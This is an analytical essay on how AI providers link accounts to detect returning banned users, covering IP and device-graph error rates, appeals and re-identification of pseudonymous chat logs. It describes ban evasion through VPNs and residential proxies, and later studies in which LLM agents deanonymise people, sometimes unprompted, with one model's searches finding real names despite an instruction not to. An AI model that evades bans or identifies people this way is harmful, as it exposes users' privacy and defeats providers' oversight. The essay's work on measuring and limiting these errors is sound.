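The organisations behind the study stand to gain from a bad result. CIMM (2025) commissioned it with Go Addressable, a trade body led by television distributors, which have reliable records of their own subscribers. In the announcement, Go Addressable's director urged advertisers towards "more deterministic identifiers", which its members can offer. Truthset sells checking services, which the study makes look necessary.

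I still believe the general picture, though I am less confident in the exact figure. The vendors could disagree because they cover different homes, but that doesn't explain why they list almost three times as many addresses per home as the internet providers do.

Truthset's 13% comes from testing whether an IP address belonged to a particular home or email address. An AI provider comparing two accounts needs to know only whether they share a home. A vendor could get that right for two phones even if it placed both at the wrong street address, so the 13% doesn't estimate how often an AI provider would be wrong about two accounts.

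### Why vendors used to report 97%

Device-graph companies once advertised much better accuracy figures. In *When Evaluating Cross-Device Graph Technology, Look Beyond Match Accuracy*, Maheshwari wrote that vendors claimed 70% to 97%. He led cross-device technology at Neustar, a marketing-data company, and had spent a year evaluating these products. Some of these claims had outside support. The measurement company Nielsen found Tapad's graph 91.2% accurate and Drawbridge's 97.3% accurate, according to AdExchanger's *Drawbridge Rolls Out DIY Cross-Device Graphs*.

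These claims were about links between devices, so they don't contradict Truthset's figure for links to homes. But AdExchanger noted that "accuracy" also counts pairs of devices that a vendor correctly leaves unlinked. Abraham pointed out in *It's Time To Rethink Cross-Device Accuracy* that this greatly inflates the score, because almost any two devices picked at random belong to different people.

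Suppose 1,000 people each have one phone and one laptop. Of the million possible phone-laptop pairs, only 1,000 are correct. If a vendor links 1,000 pairs and gets 130 right, it has made 870 false links and missed 870 real ones, so its precision and recall are both 13%. Its accuracy is 99.8%, because it judged 998,260 of the million pairs correctly, but a vendor that made no links would have an accuracy of 99.9%.

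Maheshwari thought the vendors were instead quoting precision and calling it accuracy. That would make the figures more impressive, but they would still not count missed links. In his example, a person has five identifiers, and the graph groups two of them with one of a stranger's. Precision is 67% (two of three), but recall is 40% (two of five).

An AI provider could likewise claim that its system for linking accounts is 97% accurate. Outsiders should then ask what share of the system's links are right, and what share of the real links it finds.

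### Which errors an AI provider would share

An AI provider has better data than the vendors in some ways, because it records the time of each request itself and most of its users log in. The table shows which causes of error these advantages remove.

| Cause | Kind of error | Does an AI provider share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Old links with unclear dates | False links | No, if it uses the times in its own log |
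| Guessing a home from an IP address | False links | No, because it can compare accounts without knowing where anyone lives |
| Cleared cookies | Missed links | Rarely, for users who log in |
| Missing IPv6 addresses | Missed links | No, if it records them and compares them properly |
| Addresses that pass to somebody else | False links | Yes, when it compares accounts from different weeks |
| Offices, hostels and mobile carriers | False links | Yes |
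| VPNs and other proxies | Both | Yes, and people who want to avoid detection will choose them |

A login can keep a user's history together after they clear their cookies. *GraphTrack* (2022), which presents a method for linking devices, describes how a tracker that relies on cookies may split one device's history in two when its user clears them or switches to private browsing. A chatbot user who does either and then logs back in is still using the same account. However, the login doesn't connect that account to a second one, so the provider still needs other evidence for the links it most wants to make.

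#### Evidence from a service with logins

Facebook is a closer comparison than television advertising, because its users log in and it also has to deal with fake accounts. In *Towards A User-Level Understanding of IPv6 Behavior*, Li and Freeman (2020) studied large random samples of Facebook's traffic from early 2020 and millions of accounts that the company had identified as abusive.

Most of Facebook's traffic at the time still used the older system, IPv4, which has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so people have to share them. Only a third of the IPv4 addresses in the study had a single Facebook user on a given day, and one address had 830,000 users in a week.

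People also changed addresses quickly. Of the pairings of a user with an IPv4 address that Li and Freeman saw on 19 April, 66% had not appeared in the previous 27 days. If a provider compares a new account's address with those a banned user had a month ago, many of the old addresses will therefore be no use, and some may now belong to other people.

Of the IPv4 addresses with at least one abusive account, 73% also had more than ten legitimate users on the same day. Li and Freeman calculated that if Facebook acted against everyone at any address where it had seen abuse the day before, it would catch 65.8% of the day's abusive accounts but also affect 27.1% of legitimate users. If it acted only where more than 10% of accounts were abusive, it would catch only 9.7% of abusive accounts but affect just 0.16% of legitimate users.

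These percentages show that an address is a poor guide to a person, even with logins and good timestamps. They are not error rates for linking accounts, because Facebook's hypothetical rule treats everyone at an address alike, regardless of who knows whom. Facebook also caught most abusive accounts within a day, so we can learn little from the percentages about a patient user who keeps an account for months.

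IPv6 helps with some of this because it has enough addresses for each device to have its own. In the study, 95% of IPv6 addresses had only one user in a day. With the same 10% threshold, acting on IPv6 addresses would have caught 13% of abusive accounts and affected only 0.01% of legitimate users.

But the algorithm needs a change to work with IPv6. Two people in the same home usually have different IPv6 addresses, which often change daily, so a provider that compares whole addresses would miss nearly every household. The provider can instead compare the first half of each address, which devices on one home network normally share. This brings back some of the crowding, because many people can share the same half-address. Only 41% of these half-addresses had a single user over a week, and 39 of them, on AT&T's mobile network, had more than a million users each.

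#### Customers who don't know they share an address

Unlike people in an office, who can at least guess that they share a connection, customers of a mobile carrier generally have no idea that they do. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed describe how carriers conserve scarce IPv4 addresses by putting hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single one. They work at Cloudflare, which handles a great deal of traffic because it protects websites from attacks.

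One study found that websites using Cloudflare limited requests from shared internet addresses three times as often as requests from other addresses, even though bots made nearly the same share of requests from both. The median share was 4.8% for shared addresses and 4.7% for others.

The harm also varies by region. North American and European organisations got most of the IPv4 addresses decades ago, so carriers in Africa and parts of Asia have to put more customers behind each address. A provider that links accounts by IP address would probably make more false links among users in Lagos than in Toronto, even if it applied the same cutoff to both.

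Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier to recognise shared addresses from features of their traffic, such as the variety of devices behind them. It classified 98% of the addresses in their test correctly. An AI provider could use a classifier like this to list shared addresses, then ignore them when linking accounts. That would work better than a limit on *N* alone, which fails when only a few of a carrier's customers use the provider.

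#### Strangers who borrow a home address

A residential proxy is harder to recognise because it sends a stranger's traffic through an ordinary home connection. Attackers use networks of these proxies to hide behind hijacked consumer addresses (Reuters, *Google disrupts large residential proxy network*, 2026). The household may not know that one of its devices is part of the network.

Criminals use these networks heavily. In one week in June 2026, Google saw 316 groups of attackers using addresses that it believed belonged to one network, NetNut, according to Krebs on Security (2026). US authorities seized NetNut's website in July. Google had also acted against another large network, IPIDEA, in January, so closing one network does not end the trade in these addresses.

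If a banned fraudster's traffic goes out through the home internet connection of the three people in the worked example, the provider sees four accounts at what looks like a normal family address. After they share the address for four days, each pair has a weight of 4/4 = 1, and the algorithm links the fraudster to the whole family. Neither a limit on *N* nor a list of carriers' shared addresses would prevent this.

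A fraudster can use a proxy to send each of his accounts through a different home's internet connection, so the algorithm never links them. It instead falsely links an account to the innocent family whose connection it uses. This is one reason an IP address should be only part of the evidence. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic combined IP addresses with request metadata and other technical indicators when it investigated distillation campaigns against Claude, which also used proxy services.

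#### Measuring the error rate

A provider could measure its own error rate with a panel like Comscore's, because it can't use the rates from Facebook or television advertising. Volunteers would tell the provider which accounts they hold and who else uses their connection, and the provider would check whether its system had linked the right accounts. It should recruit people in offices, hostels and countries where carriers give many customers the same address, because a panel of ordinary homes would miss the places where false links are most likely.

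Volunteers have no reason to hide, so testing with them would make the provider look better at finding banned users than it is. The provider could test evasion separately by closing some testers' accounts and paying them to return unnoticed, using new email addresses, VPNs and residential connections that their owners have agreed to lend. The share who succeeded would give a rough estimate of how many real banned users get back in.

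## Acting on a link that may be wrong

When software flags a new account as probably belonging to somebody the provider has banned, staff have to decide what to do without being sure. Advertisers routinely act on uncertain links, and a wrong one usually just wastes an advert. Even so, PPC Land interprets the scoring rule of the 2015 Drawbridge contest as an early acknowledgement that a wrong link is worse than a missing one.

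An AI provider's linking errors can do more harm than an advertiser's. A false link can send police to an innocent person's home, and a missed link can leave a dangerous user undetected, as in Tumbler Ridge.

### Why a good test can give mostly false matches

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 30 of them opened by dangerous users it had already banned. Its matching test finds 90% of those 30 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else's accounts. The test would find 27 of the 30 but also flag about 1,000 other accounts, so only 27 of about 1,027 matches would be right, a precision of under 3%. If the provider banned every match, it would ban about 37 innocent people for each dangerous one.

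Precision depends on the base rate, the share of accounts that belong to the people the provider is looking for. If the provider used the same test to look for 3,000 returning spammers, it would get 2,700 true matches and still only about 1,000 false ones, a precision of 73%. The provider therefore can't assume that precision measured on spammers also holds for people it banned over threats of violence, who are much rarer.

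A second test helps a great deal, even if it is less accurate than the first. Suppose staff apply it only to the 1,027 matches, and it also finds 90% of the accounts it should but wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| Accounts | Opened by banned dangerous users | Everyone else's | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 999,970 | 0.003% |
| Flagged by the first test | 27 | 1,000 | 3% |
| Flagged by both tests | 24 | 10 | 71% |

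Bayes' rule gives the same result. Each positive test multiplies the odds that a match is right by the test's recall divided by its false-positive rate. The odds start at about 1 to 33,000. The first test multiplies them by 900 (0.9/0.001), to 1 to 37, and the second multiplies them by 90 (0.9/0.01), to about 2.4 to 1. With the second test added, the provider misses six of the 30 accounts instead of three.

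#### When two tests make the same mistake

The multiplication works only if the tests are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. Tests for linking accounts are rarely independent. If two sisters share a flat, they may also share a laptop and their mother's payment card. Software that compares internet addresses, devices and cards would report three matches between their accounts, but all three would come from the sisters living together.

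Suppose 100 of the 1,000 false matches are people who live with a banned user, and half of them share a device or card with that user. If the second test compares devices and cards, it will flag those 50 people, plus 1% of the other 900. That leaves 59 false matches instead of 10, and precision falls from 71% to 29%.

Human review isn't necessarily independent of the software either. A reviewer who knows the software has matched two accounts may read an ordinary similarity, such as a shared interest in a video game, as confirmation. The provider could hide the software's result from reviewers and mix in pairs of accounts it knows belong to different people. The share of those pairs that reviewers call a match would be a direct estimate of their false-positive rate.

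### How much weight to give each kind of error

The contest's organisers scored entries with a measure called F0.5. It comes from a family of scores that combine precision, *p*, and recall, *r*:

*F* = (1 + β²)*pr* / (β²*p* + *r*)

The number β (beta) sets how much recall counts relative to precision. At β = 1, the two count equally and the formula gives the F-1 score. At β = 0.5, precision counts for more, so a system with precision 0.9 and recall 0.5 scores 1.25 × 0.45 / 0.725 = 0.78, while one with precision 0.5 and recall 0.9 scores 1.25 × 0.45 / 1.025 = 0.55.

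| System | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision 0.9, recall 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Precision 0.5, recall 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Advertising researchers did not settle on one weighting. A similar contest a year later used F1, according to *Cross-Device User Matching Based on Massive Browse Logs* (2016).

The third-place entry in the 2015 contest matched devices to cookies much better with a trained model than with simple rules about shared IP addresses alone. Díaz-Morales (2015), in *Cross-Device Tracking: Matching Devices and Cookies*, first used those rules to list possible cookies for each device. The lists contained the right cookies for 98.3% of devices, but also so many strangers' cookies that the rules alone scored 0.5. A model trained on 67 features of each device, each cookie and their shared addresses raised the score to 0.875, and further refinements raised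 it to 0.88.

Díaz-Morales also found that the model did far better when only one cookie looked plausible. On the 62% of devices whose second-best candidate scored below 0.1, the average F0.5 was above 0.99. A provider could let software act only on such clear cases. But it should not expect the same scores, because the contest method always assigned at least one cookie to each device, while almost every account in a safety log matches no banned user.

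A provider should also weight precision and recall differently for different actions. When software only chooses which matches a person will review, recall should count for more, as in F2, because the reviewer can reject false matches. The provider should still limit how many false matches it accepts, because at ten minutes each, the 1,027 matches would take about 170 hours to review, and staff would look into the accounts of 1,000 people who had done nothing wrong.

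Precision should count for more than recall when deciding on a ban, so F0.5 is a reasonable way to compare two systems. But it is a poor test of whether either is good enough, since a system that scores 0.78 may still be wrong about one ban in ten. The provider would do better to set a minimum precision and then, among the systems that meet it, choose the one that finds the most banned users.

F-scores are unsuitable for deciding whether to refer someone to the police, because they average over many cases and a referral concerns one person. The provider also has to judge whether the threat is credible, as well as whether the link is right.

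A weak link alone is a poor reason to refer someone to the police, even though a missed killer is much worse than a mistaken police visit. In the example, referring everyone would mean 1,027 visits to reach 27 dangerous users. If one in a hundred such users would have attacked somebody, the visits would prevent at most 0.27 attacks on average. Police would also learn to disregard the provider's referrals. The provider seldom has to choose between referring someone on a weak link and doing nothing, because a second check can remove most of the false matches within hours.

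### Suspected, probable and confirmed links

Health agencies face the same problem when they must respond to an outbreak before test results arrive. They use case definitions, written criteria that sort patients by the strength of the evidence. In an Ebola outbreak, someone with a sudden high fever who has been in contact with a patient is a suspected case. The case becomes probable if a clinician has assessed it or if the person died untested after contact with a confirmed patient. Only a positive laboratory test confirms it.

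Staff handle suspected and confirmed Ebola cases differently. They isolate suspected patients immediately but keep them apart from confirmed ones, because a patient who turns out to have malaria could otherwise catch Ebola while waiting for the test result. A suspected patient who tests negative is no longer counted as a case, and an AI provider should be able to withdraw a link just as easily.

Because the base rate of HIV is low among people at low risk, many of their positive screening results are false. Laboratories therefore don't diagnose HIV from a single positive screening test. They follow it with a test of a different design, which is less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

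An AI provider could grade its links in the same way:

| Grade | Evidence | What the provider may do | What it should not do yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected | One sign, such as a shared internet address | Run a second check on data it already holds | Restrict the account |
| Probable | Two signs that a shared home or office would not explain, and a reviewer who agrees | Limit risky features for a few days; ask the user to verify who they are | Ban the person permanently; tell other companies |
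| Confirmed | Evidence that separates one person from those around them, such as an admission or the same verified identity document | Ban the account and offer an appeal | Call the police because of the link alone |

The order of the checks matters too. If the provider asked for an identity document after the first test, it would ask 1,000 innocent people for one, but if it waited until after a second independent test, it would ask ten.

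Police referrals need a separate decision about the threat, which may not depend on any link between accounts. If the case for calling the police depends on reading two accounts together, staff should confirm the link first. If an emergency leaves no time for that, they should tell the police that the link is only probable and what evidence supports it.

This scheme is weakest against determined evaders, who will not admit anything or hand over a passport, so many of the most dangerous users would never get past "probable". The provider can renew the limits on their accounts after another review. But it shouldn't treat a refusal to show a document as proof, because many innocent people would rather lose access to a chatbot than send the provider a copy of their passport.

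OpenAI already follows a similar order with child sexual abuse images. Its software compares uploaded images with known ones and uses classifiers to look for new ones. According to OpenAI's EU transparency report for 2024, when a classifier flags an image, the company removes it temporarily and a human moderator reviews it. The company removes the image permanently and reports it to the US clearing house for such cases only if the moderator judges it illegal. The temporary removal is easy to undo if the classifier was wrong.

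#### Asking about a link without exposing the other person

Health workers who trace the contacts of someone with a sexually transmitted infection tell each contact that they may have been exposed, but not by whom. A provider should be just as discreet when it questions someone it suspects is a banned user returning. If it writes, "This account appears to belong to the person we banned for threatening a school," and the link is wrong, the message may tell a mother about her son's ban. The provider could instead ask the account holder to verify who uses the account, without describing the other account or its owner.

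This has two weaknesses. In a household of two, she can guess whom the question is about, just as someone with only one sexual partner can guess the source of an infection. She also can't dispute the evidence without knowing something about it, whereas a contact who hears about an infection can take a test. A fair compromise is to wait until she appeals and then tell her the kind of evidence, for instance that the account shares a device with one the provider closed.

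### OpenAI's ladder of penalties

OpenAI's developer guide describes what happens when an app's user makes suspicious biology or chemistry requests. At the mildest level, OpenAI delays the reply while it runs more checks, then either sends the reply or stops the request. After a "high confidence" violation, it blocks the user's safety identifier. If the app as a whole keeps producing high-risk requests, usually for seven days after a warning email, the developer's organisation loses access to the model.

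The delay is a sensible first step because a mistake only makes the user wait a short time. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean the company has found a violation.

The next step is far harsher because, as of late November 2026, OpenAI still could not unblock an identifier, even though it promises in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) to reverse an enforcement action when an appeal succeeds. The developer could restore access by giving the person a new identifier. But a banned user would get back in the same way, and the guide asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. A developer correcting OpenAI's mistake therefore has to do something that looks like helping someone evade a block.

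The developer, too, may not know why OpenAI blocked the user. OpenAI's technical reference *Safety* describes how developers can look up a warning or deactivation, but the field for the reason can be empty.

OpenAI treats suspected hacking more cautiously. Its cybersecurity rules state that the system may sometimes flag legitimate security research. The limits they describe are temporary, and a user who loses access can ask support to restore it before a seven-day period ends. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a milder measure for its coding product: software sends high-risk requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Both measures would suit a probable link well, since the provider can lift them once it has checked the link.

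More recently, OpenAI has restricted the sharing of devices and cards without deciding who owns which account. On about 2 November 2026, it began limiting how many paid accounts could use one device or payment card, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). A family that shares a computer could reach the limit without OpenAI accusing anyone of being a banned user. 机器之心 also reported a wave of complaints on 8 November from people whose accounts had disappeared, some without an email notice. OpenAI had not explained the closures, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were related to shared devices.

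### What appeals can and cannot correct

A ban based on a correct link can still be wrong if the original ban was a mistake. In October 2026 OpenAI closed a security researcher's account for "Cyber Abuse" after he used its tools to analyse the software in his own Samsung television. 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) reports that the company apologised and restored the account 11 days later. If he had opened a second account in the meantime, a system with perfect matching would have linked it to the first and banned him again. If 90% of a provider's original bans and 90% of its links are right, and the errors are unrelated, only 81% of the bans it bases on those links will be right.

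The researcher's case had attracted a lot of attention online. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter describes being banned for the same offence after pasting in security specialists' CVs. The reply, which looked like a form letter, rejected the recruiter's appeal and ruled out another. Nobody has verified the recruiter's story, but the outcome of an appeal should not depend on how many followers somebody has.

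Anthropic publishes more about its bans than OpenAI does on its main transparency page. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals for January to June 2026. The January edition listed 1.45 million bans for the previous six months, so bans rose almost eightfold.

Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports that 4% of 36,000 appeals succeeded in the second half of 2024. In the first half of 2026, about 11% succeeded. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or become more willing to admit them.

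These figures do not give an error rate. Successful appeals amount to 0.4% of the bans in early 2026, which probably underestimates the share that were wrong, because only 3.5% of banned accounts led to an appeal and some wrongly banned people give up. If the 11% success rate for appeals applied to every ban, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts, but that is probably too high, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. Anthropic's totals also combine different kinds of ban, including those for opening an account in an unsupported country, and do not show how many relied on a link to another account.

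OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests and child-safety reports, but not for bans or appeals. OpenAI publishes its European figures on complaints in separate spreadsheets, which count some warnings as suspensions, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. The section on accuracy and error in OpenAI's report for 2024 contains no error rate. OpenAI wrote there that people typically review the violations that lead to account closures, and that its moderation software had improved by 42% on an internal test. It did not give the starting score, so outsiders cannot work out how often the software is wrong.

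European rules may lead providers to publish better accuracy figures. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, places its heaviest duties on the largest services. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) reports that the European Commission added ChatGPT to that group on 31 August 2026, with a January 2027 deadline to comply. Maynard notes in *EU DSA VLOP Dashboard Data* that the standard reporting template now includes precision and recall for automated detection. But those figures will probably measure how well software recognises forbidden content, and a provider could do that well while linking the wrong accounts.

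Social media users in the EU can also take a dispute to an outside body. The Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, ruled for the user in more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions, according to RTÉ's *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints to social media appeals body*. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the platforms' overall error rate is lower than that. But the rulings still suggest that a company's own reviewers leave many mistakes uncorrected. The centre's list of platforms includes no AI provider.

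An appeal helps someone banned over a false link only if they can still file it and get their work back. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, people can log in to a banned account to file an appeal, and those banned for breaking the usage policy can also export their data. A provider that has told other companies about a ban should also tell them when it withdraws the ban.

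When an appeal against a link succeeds, staff should look for other people with the same problem, starting with every account that the same rule flagged. A bad matching rule catches everyone in the same hostel or behind the same mobile carrier's address, and most of them won't appeal. OpenAI made a similar group correction after a fault led it to suspend some accounts by mistake on 5 June 2026. Status updates preserved in Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026) describe the company restoring the accounts as a group within hours.

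To measure its error rate, a provider would have to check bans that nobody appealed. Every six months, it could give 1,000 randomly chosen link-based bans to reviewers who had not worked on the original decisions. If they found 30 wrong, the estimate would be 3%, give or take about one percentage point. Reviewers would still miss some false links that look convincing, so the provider should publish the figure separately for each kind of evidence, as Anthropic already does for its child-safety reports. Outsiders could then see whether bans based on shared addresses are wrong more often than bans based on payment cards.

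## Testing whether pseudonymous logs still identify people

Reviewers rechecking a provider's bans and engineers studying why an agent deleted the wrong folder both have to read the conversations involved. Replacing the account number with a random code hides only that field. The conversation may still identify the person who wrote it or someone they wrote about.

The text of a pseudonymous record may contain a detail that identifies someone directly, such as the signature on a letter that a user asked the model to correct. It may contain several ordinary details that together fit only one person. Somebody may also match the record with an outside dataset, such as a staff directory or the same user's earlier conversations under her own name.

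### How four ordinary facts can single out one person

Suppose a researcher reads a month of one user's conversations. The user lives in a city of 500,000 people and never gives her name, but she mentions four harmless facts on different days. The shares in the table are invented.

| What she mentions | Share of residents | Residents expected to fit everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| She teaches in a secondary school | 1 in 100 | 5,000 |
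| She lives in a certain suburb | 1 in 20 | 250 |
| She sings in a choir | 1 in 25 | 10 |
| She ran the city's marathon this year | 1 in 200 | 0.05 |

The expected number of people in the city with these four traits is 0.05, so a search for one would usually find nobody. The researcher knows that one such person exists, because that person wrote the conversations, so there is about a 95% chance that nobody else in the city fits.

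Multiplying the shares assumes that the facts are independent, which is rarely quite true. Here it assumes that choir singers are as common among teachers in that suburb as among everybody else. If a fifth of teachers sang in choirs, the expected number would rise to 0.25, and the chance that somebody else also fits would be about 22%.

The researcher still doesn't have her name, but he could compare the marathon's published results with the staff pages of local schools. A name that appeared on both would probably be hers, and he would then know whose health, marriage or money troubles he had been reading about.

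### From search logs to browsing habits

In August 2006, the internet company AOL published the searches of about 650,000 customers for researchers to use, replacing each username with a number. *The New York Times* soon traced one number to a widow in Georgia, who had searched for services in her town and for people with her surname.

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested the same AOL search data with an AI agent that could search the web. They removed histories in which people had searched for their own names, then chose 40 in which the same places, jobs or interests kept coming up. The agent named 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Most AOL customers would have been harder to identify than these 40, but the web still held enough information to identify these 10 from searches that were almost twenty years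 old.

Locations can be just as revealing. In 2013, de Montjoye and colleagues found that four records of where and when someone was were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile-phone dataset. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. To identify a phone's owner, an attacker would need to know where that person was on four occasions, and a colleague or former partner often does. A safety log records the time and rough location of every request.

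Device-graph research shows that habits can also reconnect records after an identifier changes. According to *GraphTrack*, when Zimmeck and colleagues matched 126 people's phones and computers with an F-1 score of 0.91, they used the Bhattacharyya coefficient to measure how similar two devices' habits were. This coefficient multiplies the two devices' shares of visits to each website, takes the square root of each product, and adds up the results. If a phone divides its visits equally between a news site and a chess site, and a laptop between the chess site and a bank, the score is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, compared with 1 for identical habits.

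Later studies with larger samples support this finding. *GraphTrack* describes a method that outperformed Zimmeck and colleagues' method on their own data and on a dataset of 154,000 users. In *Rethinking Fingerprinting*, Crichton, Cranor and Christin (2025) used two years of browsing records from about 150,000 daily users to test whether a tracker could recognise people whose cookie or address had changed. Their model identified the right user in 71.5% of cases when it had at least ten to fifteen days of browsing after the change.

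This weakens the protection from monthly codes, because the teacher will probably ask about the same choir and exam syllabus in March and April.

### What language models have changed

Most of these older methods needed structured data, such as lists of websites or times. Conversations are prose, so an investigator had to read them and follow up each clue, which was too expensive to do for more than a few people. Language models can now do both cheaply.

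In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its AI had conducted with professionals about their use of AI, after redacting some identifying details. In 125 of them, scientists described a recent research project from idea to result. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 of these interviews that mentioned published work and had an agent search for the publications. Li judged that the agent found the right publication for six interviews. Some of these publications were theses, which identify the scientist because they have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or admitted doubting their own technical skills.

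Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Consent is a reasonable defence if people understood what they were agreeing to. But Li points out that the script for the general-workforce interviews included a promise that nothing would be "personally attributed to you". A provider that shares a safety log could not use this defence, because it never asked for consent.

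#### Tests with known answers

Lermen and colleagues used an agent to try to identify scientists from the same interviews, and judged that it had correctly named nine of 33 and wrongly named two. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the interviewees' real names, so these counts rest on the researchers' own checks. To test the method on people whose identities were known, they used 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and usernames, and gave an agent a summary of what each person had posted. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%) and wrongly named 25. Each profile cost $1 to $4.

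The researchers acknowledge that people who link to their own CV are easier to find than people who want to hide. The 67% figure is therefore probably too high for pseudonymous accounts in general.

A second experiment tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The software turned each person's profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and used it to shortlist 100 accounts. One language model then chose the best candidate, and another checked the choice. With the cutoff set so that 99% of its answers were right, this system found 45% of the matches. Embeddings alone found 4%, and a method adapted from a well-known attack on film ratings found 0.1%.

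People are easier to identify when they have written more. When Lermen and colleagues tried to match film fans across discussion groups on Reddit, they matched 3% of those who had mentioned just one film in both places, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A researcher is therefore much more likely to be able to identify a user from their whole history than from a single conversation.

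#### Results from chatbot conversations

People write differently to a chatbot than they do in public forum posts. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested an identification attack on real conversations from two collections. WildChat contains general chatbot use, with a median of 45 user-written words per conversation, and SWE-Chat contains programmers' exchanges with coding agents. The researchers treated the most recent quarter of each collection as anonymous and compared it with the earlier conversations, whose accounts they knew. They counted a person as identified if the attack linked at least one of that person's anonymous conversations to the right earlier account.

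The test also included people with no earlier account in the data, and the attack was set to wrongly match 10% of them. At that setting, it identified 50–75% of the programmers but at most about 10% of WildChat users. The figure for programmers is based on only about 30 people.

Allowing a 10% false-match rate is a lenient way to judge the attack. Suppose a log covers 1,000 people whose earlier accounts the attacker knows and 10,000 whose earlier accounts the attacker doesn't know. If the attack performed as it did on WildChat, it would identify about 100 people and wrongly match about 1,000 others. Some people in the log would be exposed, but the attacker couldn't easily tell which matches were right. A provider looking for banned users has the same base-rate problem.

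The attack also requires earlier conversations whose authors are known. The provider has these, but an outsider seldom does. An employee with access to both the pseudonymous log and the named accounts may therefore be a greater threat than an outsider with a search engine.

Outsiders sometimes identify people from pseudonymous logs. Ko and colleagues masked names, email addresses and file paths in 30 ChatGPT conversations from their own research group, then gave them to an agent with web access. The agent correctly named one person by combining an employer, a research topic, a rough location and the timing of some events. Most of the other conversations pointed only to a broad group of people.

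Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, ran the largest test on interview text in which the correct identities were known. They generated 822 fictional interviews from public facts about real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names. The five best of 15 model set-ups each identified 47–48% of these people. For the six strongest set-ups, 89–97% of the answers the model marked as high-confidence were right, so an attacker could automatically discard most of the wrong guesses.

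The success rate fell without web search, but three models that anyone can download still named 15–28% of the people from what they had learned in training.

These people were mostly easier targets than ordinary chatbot users, since many were journalists, filmmakers, company founders or professors with their own web pages. The models confidently and correctly named an average of 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, probably because a professor's employer and publications are easy to look up and shared by few other people. When Wen and Li searched for the participants in all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up over repeated searches. At that rate, a log of a million people would expose 34,000 of them. The search used smaller models than the best in the main test, so it may have missed some matches.

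#### Agents that identify people without being asked

Safety staff increasingly use AI to read logs, so an agent may identify someone during routine work. Ko and colleagues tested this by giving models pairs of small tables, one anonymous and one not, that had one person in common. They asked the models routine questions, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70–80% of cases, and GPT-5 in up to 25%.

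An instruction to protect privacy cut Claude's average from 77% to 7% on these routine questions, with a small loss of usefulness. But such an instruction may change what an agent writes more than what it looks up. When Wen and Li told models not to identify anyone, Gemini 3.1 Pro did not correctly name anyone, but its searches returned the person's real name for 62% of the transcripts. A provider that lets agents with web access read its log should therefore check their searches as well as their reports. The agents may also send details from private conversations to another company in their search terms.

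### What removing names leaves behind

Software can find names, organisations and places in text and replace them with labels. This is worth doing because it stops a reviewer from recognising a neighbour by accident and makes every kind of attack somewhat harder. Suppose the mother in Leeds had written, "Tom hurt his knee captaining the under-18s in the county final, and the doctor gave him these." The software would replace "Tom" with a label, but anyone who found a report of the match could restore the name and learn that he might have a drug problem.

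Wen and Li measured how much various edits help. They averaged the results of 12 set-ups on 143 transcripts that at least one model had already solved, so the success rates start high.

| Edit | Characters changed | Average share identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% |
| Mask names and similar terms | 0.4% | 62% |
| Mask them and paraphrase the rest | 1.5% | 46% |
| Delete the passages that a model trained on earlier attacks marks as risky | 2.6% | 35% |
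| Replace true details with false ones | 0.9% | 34% |

After masking, at least one of the attackers still identified 85% of the people. The masking software looks for certain kinds of words, but a person can often be identified by the combination of a job, a project and a period of time, all described in ordinary language.

Adding false details works best in the table, but it is the least suitable method for a safety log because an investigator might believe them. The false details also failed to mislead some of the models, which treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Deleting risky passages is more promising, though a threat assessor may need the same passages that identify somebody.

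Pham and colleagues found that rewriting barely helped against an attacker who already had the user's earlier conversations. They tried one tool that makes everyone's style more formal and another that removes names and verbal habits. Neither hides the subjects a person keeps returning to, and the attacker needs to link only one conversation.

### Two tests from US health law

US health-privacy law offers two ways to decide whether a record still identifies somebody, which HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) calls Safe Harbor and Expert Determination. Under Safe Harbor, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, IP addresses, most dates and any place smaller than a state. It must also have no actual knowledge that somebody could identify a patient from what remains, as Foley & Lardner's *Office of Civil Rights Releases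 Guidance on De-Identification of PHI* explains.

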